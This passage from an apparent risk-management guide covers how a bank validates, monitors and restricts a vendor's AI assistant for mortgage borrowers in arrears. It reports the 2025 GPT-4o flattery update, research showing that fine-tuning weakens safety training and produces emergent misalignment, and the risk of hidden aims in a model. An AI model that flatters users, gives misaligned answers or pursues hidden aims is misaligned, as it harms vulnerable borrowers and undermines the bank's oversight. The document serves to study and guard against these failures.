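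AFTUNE would prove that the provider did the agreed calculation. Every check would pass even if the agreed training produced an assistant that gives in to pleading borrowers.

### An update that passed its maker's tests

Even a well-meant change that the vendor discloses and tests can make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and praised poor ideas. OpenAI said it also fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

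OpenAI explained in early May that its automated evaluations had looked good and that a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the tests it used to decide on the release measured flattery. The company thought the flattery came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that limited flattery.

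An arrears assistant with the same fault would be dangerous, because when it agrees with a pleading borrower it can promise her something the bank doesn't offer. The 300 hard conversations would be a better guide to this fault than a satisfaction survey or the average failure rate. If failures rose from 24 before an update to 45 after it, an increase that large would be very unlikely to occur by chance (p is about 0.007). A satisfaction survey would miss the problem because borrowers like hearing that they can skip a payment, and the average failure rate might not change much if few borrowers plead.

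The case also shows why general quality scores can't replace a buyer's own tests. OpenAI had more data on GPT-4o than any customer did, but it had not written a test for this fault. Businesses that used a dated version of GPT-4o through the API kept the old model, which would have protected them from the fault. If they had later moved to a new version without testing it, though, they would only have postponed the problem.

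### What further training can undo

The vendor may fine-tune the assistant on another batch of arrears conversations even if the developer and host change nothing. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that the developer's safety training adjusted, and it can weaken the effects of that training even when the new examples are harmless.

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, then sent each model 330 harmful requests. The share of requests that got clearly harmful answers rose from about 6% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16% for Llama 2. Both models are old, and the figures may be very different for a model sold in late 2026, but the experiment is close to what the vendor does.

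In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors found that narrow training on bad examples can lead to bad conduct on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a security class.

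The later experiment closest to the bank's business used bad financial advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Replications have been less consistent than those numbers suggest:

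- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes.
- Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses the damage. Most of that rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers.
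- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, so a model can look normal on one set of questions and bad on another.

The effect is real but hard to predict. It appeared in two of 12 models, which is consistent with a true share anywhere from 2% to 48%. It was also concentrated in large models, which is worrying because buyers mostly rent those. However, these experiments used training sets full of bad examples. If the vendor trained on 6,000 old staff conversations and staff break the policy in 0.3% of them, only about 18 would contain a bad promise. The arrears assistant is more likely to lose safeguards after harmless training, which would put borrowers who mention self-harm at the greatest risk.

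Repairs need testing too. In the experiment with risky financial data, the researchers adjusted the damaged model's internal activity toward honesty. Its honesty score rose to 79.4%, well above where it had started, so a vendor could truthfully report that its fix had restored honesty even though the model still gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also cites work by Dubiński and co-authors, who found that three common remedies reduced misalignment, but particular triggers, including harmless-looking prompts, could still bring it out. After a repair, the bank should include test messages that resemble the training conversations, since a leftover fault may appear only in response to them.

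*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) offers a design that the bank could ask its vendor to follow. It measures eight kinds of misconduct before and after fine-tuning, and pairs each harmful training set with a similar harmless one. It also reports refusals, ability and coherence separately, because a model that has simply become worse at writing can look misaligned. For the assistant, the comparison would be

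effect of the arrears examples = (rate after arrears training − rate before) − (rate after harmless training − rate before)

Suppose the developer's original model gives a harmful answer to 1% of dangerous requests, the assistant to 9%, and a version fine-tuned on unrelated harmless text to 6%. Fine-tuning, even on harmless text, then accounts for five of the eight added percentage points, and the arrears examples account for the other three. Cleaning up those examples would remove less than half of the increase, so the vendor would do better to mix safety examples into the training data or add a filter.

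The bank can run the before-and-after comparison itself if it has an account for the developer's original model and uses the same prompt and settings for both. It doesn't need many messages to find a large effect. If fine-tuning had made the assistant answer 16% of dangerous requests, as happened to Llama 2, it would almost certainly answer at least one of 50 such requests. At a rate of 5%, the chance would still be 92%. The vendor has to supply the harmless control, because only the vendor can run the fine-tuning.

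### A monitoring plan for the arrears assistant

The bank's plan has to catch visible changes, unannounced changes, and changes in the borrowers themselves.

| What the bank collects | How often | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the conversation, model version, system prompt, settings, filter actions and customer records used | Every conversation | A change that somebody announced or that the system reports |
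| 250 replies to the 25 fixed messages, sent through the website | Weekly | A change that nobody announced |
| Replies to the 300 hard conversations | Monthly, and after any alarm | More bad promises under pressure |
| 200 random live conversations, read by people | Monthly | A higher failure rate among real borrowers |
| 300 live conversations that a judge model flags, read by people | Monthly | Borrowers whom the bank should call back |
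| Every conversation in which a borrower seems to be in distress | Within a day | Failures to pass the borrower to a colleague |

The version name in the log is only what the provider reports, so the bank needs the weekly comparison to check it. The bank should set that comparison's false-alarm rate at 1% instead of 5%. With 52 comparisons a year, it would then get about one false alarm every two years instead of two or three a year. The fixed messages should come from invented borrowers whose records never change, because a new balance would alter the replies even if the model stayed the same.

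Reading the 200 random conversations, the 300 flagged ones and about 40 involving distress takes roughly 45 hours a month at five minutes each. Over three months, the random sample grows to 600 conversations. If none contains a failure and the configuration has not changed during that time, that is just enough to support a failure rate "under 0.5%" again with 95% confidence.

A single month is less informative. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the bank should expect one failure in 200 and would see four or more only about 2% of the time, so four is a reasonable threshold for investigating. This threshold would catch a rise to 3% in its first month about 85% of the time, but a rise to 2% only 57% of the time. The judge model and borrowers' complaints may reveal a smaller rise sooner.

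The reviewers should also report results by language. In the election study, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If the assistant treated the bank's Spanish-speaking borrowers similarly, the overall failure rate would hardly show it, because refusals aren't counted as bad promises.

Few banks have time to repeat the whole validation after every small change, so the amount of new testing should depend on what has changed:

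| Event | What the bank tests again |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or any new fine-tuning | Everything, including dangerous requests unrelated to mortgages |
| A new host, filter, system prompt or tool | The hard conversations through both routes, then a new random sample if the results differ |
| A new rule in the arrears policy | Conversations in which the new rule applies, including some in which a borrower argues with it |
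| A new permission, such as moving payment dates | Everything, with a stricter threshold |
| A new group of borrowers, or a new government relief scheme | A sample from that group or about that scheme |
| The weekly comparison raises an alarm twice in a row | The hard conversations that day, and everything if failures rise or the vendor can't explain the change |
| Four or more failures in the monthly random sample | Another 400 live conversations, sorted by cause |
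| One bad reply that seriously harms a borrower | Fifty variations on that conversation |

A contract that requires notice and side-by-side access gives the bank time to deal with planned changes. For other changes, the bank needs someone to read the alarms every working day, because the assistant handles more than 300 conversations a day.

Buyers should compare each new version's results with those of the version they validated, as well as with last month's. If five updates each raise the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points, no single increase will stand out in a sample of 2,000, but the rate will have risen from 0.2% to 0.7%.

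## Reaching and recording a decision

The bank's file on the arrears assistant now contains test results, the findings of a search for hidden behavior, the vendor's certificates and a draft contract. Somebody has to use this file to make a decision, usually while the people who want the assistant on the website are waiting.

### Who should validate

| Validator | What it brings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
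| The bank's own team | Knowledge of the policy, the borrowers and the records | Often, experience of how language models fail; distance from the executives who want to launch |
| A hired firm | Specialist skills, and experience with other buyers | Knowledge of the bank, authority inside it, and a reason to risk the next contract |
| A body shared by many buyers | Lower cost per member and more influence over the vendor | Any view of one bank's policy, or any say in its decision |

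A mixture of internal and outside reviewers suits most banks. The bank's own staff can score replies and sign the verdict, a firm can design the test, and a shared body can look into claims about the developer's model. Ankura's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* suggests that banks with few staff may need outside validators or a clearer separation of duties. Outside validation is defensible if the validators have the expertise and authority to challenge a model's owners, according to ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*. A hired firm has no such authority unless the bank grants it. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) told banks to agree a written scope of work with outsiders, and that document could let the firm report directly to the bank's risk committee.

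Singapore has the most developed public material on how financial firms organize this. In March 2026 a group of 24 banks, insurers and other firms, led by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), released a toolkit that includes a 173-page operational handbook and case studies. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) describes how DBS, a Singaporean bank, rates each use of AI by materiality, tracks every model in one central repository, and makes senior management and the board accountable. DBS introduced its own coding assistant in phases, with human oversight. DBS wrote this account itself, and it would be more informative if it included how many proposals the bank had turned down.

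MAS also set up a shared body, the Future of Finance Institute, which started work in November 2026. Its tasks include sharing practical ideas and helping firms manage AI risk better, as Tan (2026) reports in *MAS' Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus*. A small bank could learn there how to run a test but would still have to run it on its own policy. Financial institutions remain accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate under MAS's final guidelines of October 2026, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The oversight duties start in October 2027, and the duties on controls over a system's life cycle start a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

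### Reporting lines, pay and deadlines

Validators must not report to a model's developers, according to *Model Risk Governance*, a set of course notes from Digital AI Finance. A bank that buys its model could follow that rule and still have the validator report to the executive who chose the product. For a bought model, validators should not report to anyone who gains from the launch either. The OCC (2011) observed that a model's users are less likely to challenge results that favor them, and may think the risk is low because the results look good. If the assistant works alone and saves $4 per conversation, the head of collections saves $40,000 a month, so she is a poor choice to supervise the validator.

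SR 26-2 says the quality of validation depends on rigor rather than on reporting lines. That is sensible for a bank with only three qualified people, but an outsider can check reporting lines more easily than a bank's claim that its own work is rigorous.

A validator's bonus shouldn't depend on the launch date or the savings. The bank should pay a hired firm a fixed fee whatever the verdict, and avoid firms that also work for the vendor.

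The harm from deadlines is harder to see. Suppose the launch date leaves one reviewer two weeks, enough time to read 960 conversations. That sample supports "under 0.5%" only if it contains no more than one failure, and an assistant that fails in 0.25% of conversations would meet that standard only about 31% of the time. The test will probably be inconclusive, and the committee will then hear that the validators found little wrong. A promise to finish the work later may not be kept, as JPMorgan's hurried approval of its risk model showed. The bank should decide in advance to restrict the assistant's use if the test is unfinished.

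### What validators must be able to do

The validators need the power to delay the purchase, restrict what the assistant is used for, require a control such as staff approval, and stop the assistant after launch. The OCC's 2011 text was blunter about this than its replacement. Banks were to forbid use of a model with significant deficiencies, or allow it "only under very tight constraints", until they resolved those deficiencies. They were to reject a model whose faults were too severe to fix.

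The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) would judge validators partly by whether they can force timely fixes. With a bought model, validators can do this by putting an end date on a restricted approval, so that the assistant comes off the website if the vendor hasn't fixed a fault by then.

Senior managers will sometimes overrule the validators, and they may be right to, since validators don't bear the consequences of delay. The bank should let only one named executive do this, and she should be senior to both the validators and the head of collections. She should write down her reasons, the risk she is accepting and the date her decision expires. Giving a reason in writing is harder than nodding in a meeting, and the record later shows who knew what. The record would also help with examiners. Three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been asking banks how they use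 advanced AI and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, as Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

The record also helps to measure validators' standing. The OCC suggested looking for cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. If management overruled validators on 11 of the 12 products they objected to in a year, the validators have little standing. A year without overruling is harder to interpret, because validators who expect to lose may stop objecting.

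### Four verdicts

The validators should give a separate verdict on each claim. A single grade for the whole product would let a good result on one claim hide a bad result on another.

| Verdict | When it applies | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The result meets the standard set before the test | Accept for that use and configuration, and monitor |
| Refuted | The result is worse than the claim allows, by more than chance would explain | Decline, or restrict to uses that the fault doesn't affect until a new version passes |
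| Not established | The test could have settled the claim but didn't | Add human review or other limits, and seek more evidence |
| Not testable with this access | No test open to the buyer could support the claim | Give the claim no weight, and limit what the model can do; decline if the use would be safe only if the claim were true |

"Not established" doesn't mean the vendor exaggerated, and the bank should say so when it reports the verdict. A refuted claim doesn't always rule out a purchase. If the vendor promised a failure rate of 0.1% and the assistant fails in 0.3% of conversations, it still does as well as the bank's staff, though the bank might trust the vendor's other figures less.

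### Claims that nobody at the bank can test

A statement from the vendor that the assistant has no hidden aims gives the bank almost no evidence, because the vendor may not know and so would probably say this whether or not it was true. Counting the statement in the assistant's favor would also reward vendors for making claims that no customer can check. The bank therefore doesn't count an untestable claim for or against the product. A search for hidden aims by an outside evaluator with deeper access is separate evidence and can still count.

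The committee can check its own reasoning by crossing the claim out of the file and asking whether it would still approve the assistant. If it wouldn't, the bank should change what the assistant is able to do. A rough estimate of the risk is

expected loss = P(harmful hidden behavior) × largest loss before someone stops it

The bank can limit the loss from a harmful hidden behavior even though it can barely estimate the probability of one. Suppose the assistant can change payment dates for all 10,000 borrowers, and each wrong change does $200 of harm. The largest possible loss is $2 million. If the bank's software allows only 20 changes a day and a person checks them every evening, the largest loss falls to $4,000. With a 3.3% chance of a harmful hidden behavior, the expected loss falls from $66,000 to $132. Even if the true chance is ten times higher, the limited assistant's expected loss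 is only $1,320, so the committee no longer needs a precise estimate of the probability.

The bank has to enforce the limit in its own software, because the model might ignore an instruction in its prompt. Limits on actions also do little to prevent harmful replies. An assistant that can't take any action on an account can still talk a borrower out of complaining to a regulator, and only people who read its replies can catch that.

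### The opinion on the arrears assistant

Suppose the committee has to decide after the reviewers have read 1,600 conversations. The validators' opinion could fit on a page:

> This validation opinion covers the arrears assistant as configured in the schedule. The requested use is answering borrowers in arrears on the website without staff approval. Claim 1, that the assistant promises unavailable relief in fewer than 0.5% of conversations, is not established, because reviewers found 4 failures in 1,600 randomly chosen conversations (0.25%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.57%). Claim 2, that it passes at least 99% of borrowers in distress to a trained colleague, is confirmed, because it missed none in 480 conversations (upper bound 0.6%). Claim 3, that it has no hidden aims, is not testable with this access and played no part in the recommendation. We recommend that the assistant be allowed to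 draft replies, each of which staff must approve, and to read account records but not change them. Reviewers will next score the unedited drafts from a new random sample of 3,900 live conversations. Twelve or fewer failures will confirm claim 1, and 28 or more will refute it. This opinion lapses after two months, or when anyone changes the configuration. The head of collections objects and wants a full launch now. If the committee agrees with her, it should record its reasons here. Signed by the head of validation, who reports to the chief risk officer.

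The validators could instead have read the last 400 conversations of the original sample, which would take only 33 hours. But a single failure would leave the claim unproven, and an assistant whose true failure rate is the observed 0.25% has only a 37% chance of getting through 400 conversations without one. It has about an 81% chance of passing the larger test. The bank should choose one test, because running both would give a bad assistant two chances to pass.

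The drafting period also gives the bank better evidence than old transcripts, because the borrowers are real and current. The bank should keep every draft as the assistant wrote it, along with staff's edits. Under the 2011 guidance, frequent overrides of a model were a sign that it needed revision, and heavy editing of the drafts would be a similar sign.

### What the restriction costs

Suppose staff cost $30 an hour and take ten minutes to handle a conversation themselves, or six minutes to approve the assistant's drafts. The vendor charges $1 per conversation. Approvers stop 60% of bad promises and add none of their own, and each one that reaches a borrower does $2,000 of harm. Staff working alone make a bad promise in 0.3% of conversations. The total cost per conversation, including harm, is then:

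| Assistant's true failure rate | Staff alone | Assistant alone | Assistant drafts, staff approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (lower bound) | $11.00 | $2.80 | $4.72 |
| 0.25% (observed) | $11.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.57% (upper bound) | $11.00 | $12.40 | $8.56 |

At the observed rate, approval costs as much as it saves. It loses a net $19,200 a month if the true rate is at the lower bound and saves a net $38,400 a month if it is at the upper bound. Drafting also beats staff working alone at all three rates, so declining the assistant would be a mistake under these assumptions.

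Two months of approval costs $60,000 in staff time. The larger test takes 325 hours, which costs $19,500 at $60 an hour per reviewer, for a total of $79,500. The bank's accounts will make this spending look less worthwhile than it is, because they leave out most of the harm to borrowers.

Approval is worthwhile whenever the failure rate is above

cost of approval / (share of bad promises stopped × harm) = $3 / (0.6 × $2,000) = 0.25%

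An assistant with a true rate of 0.4% would meet the vendor's claim, but approval would still be worth the money, so a confirmed claim shouldn't end the restriction automatically. The committee might then require approval only when a borrower pleads or mentions a bereavement, which would cost much less.

The shakiest assumption is that approvers stop 60% of bad drafts. An approver who handles 50 conversations a day would see a bad promise about once every eight working days, and could easily start approving everything. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, have questioned relying on a human in the loop and suggested that overall accountability matters more. The bank can measure the real figure by planting known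 bad drafts that its software blocks from being sent, and counting how many the approvers stop. If they stop only 20%, the approval step slows the assistant down without adding much protection.

### Whether this is worth the trouble

Many people in banking think this kind of validation is too slow and expensive, and that its results are out of date by the time it ends. Stanley reports that practitioners consider validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for tools that vendors update continuously. She adds that refusing to use a model is also risky, because attackers don't wait for validation to finish, and a bank that can't deploy AI to find its own software flaws may be less safe.

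Reviewing the 1,600 conversations took 133 hours, the larger test takes 325, and the monthly monitoring takes about 540 hours a year. At $60 an hour, this work costs about $60,000 in the first year, an eighth of the $480,000 a year that the assistant could save by working alone. If the vendor releases three new versions and the bank repeats the larger test for each, the cost rises to nearly $120,000. A bank with a tenth of the conversations would pay about the same amount but save only a tenth as much. Such a bank should share the work, keep staff approval permanently, or do without the assistant.

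But few uses need this much work. A tool that looks for software flaws could start within days if an engineer confirms each finding, since a false alarm wastes only her time. The long test can wait until someone proposes letting the tool change live systems. Regulators broadly accept this approach. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management*, a MAS review of banks' practices described independent validation or peer review before deployment, depending on how material the risk was. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued for lighter regulation of low-risk AI uses, as Campbell reports in *Bowman* (2026).

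Test results go out of date, but the bank keeps its test conversations, scoring rules and trained reviewers, so the second validation is quicker to set up than the first. Restrictions last even longer, because a cap of 20 payment-date changes a day also limits the damage from next year's model, including damage from faults nobody has tested for.
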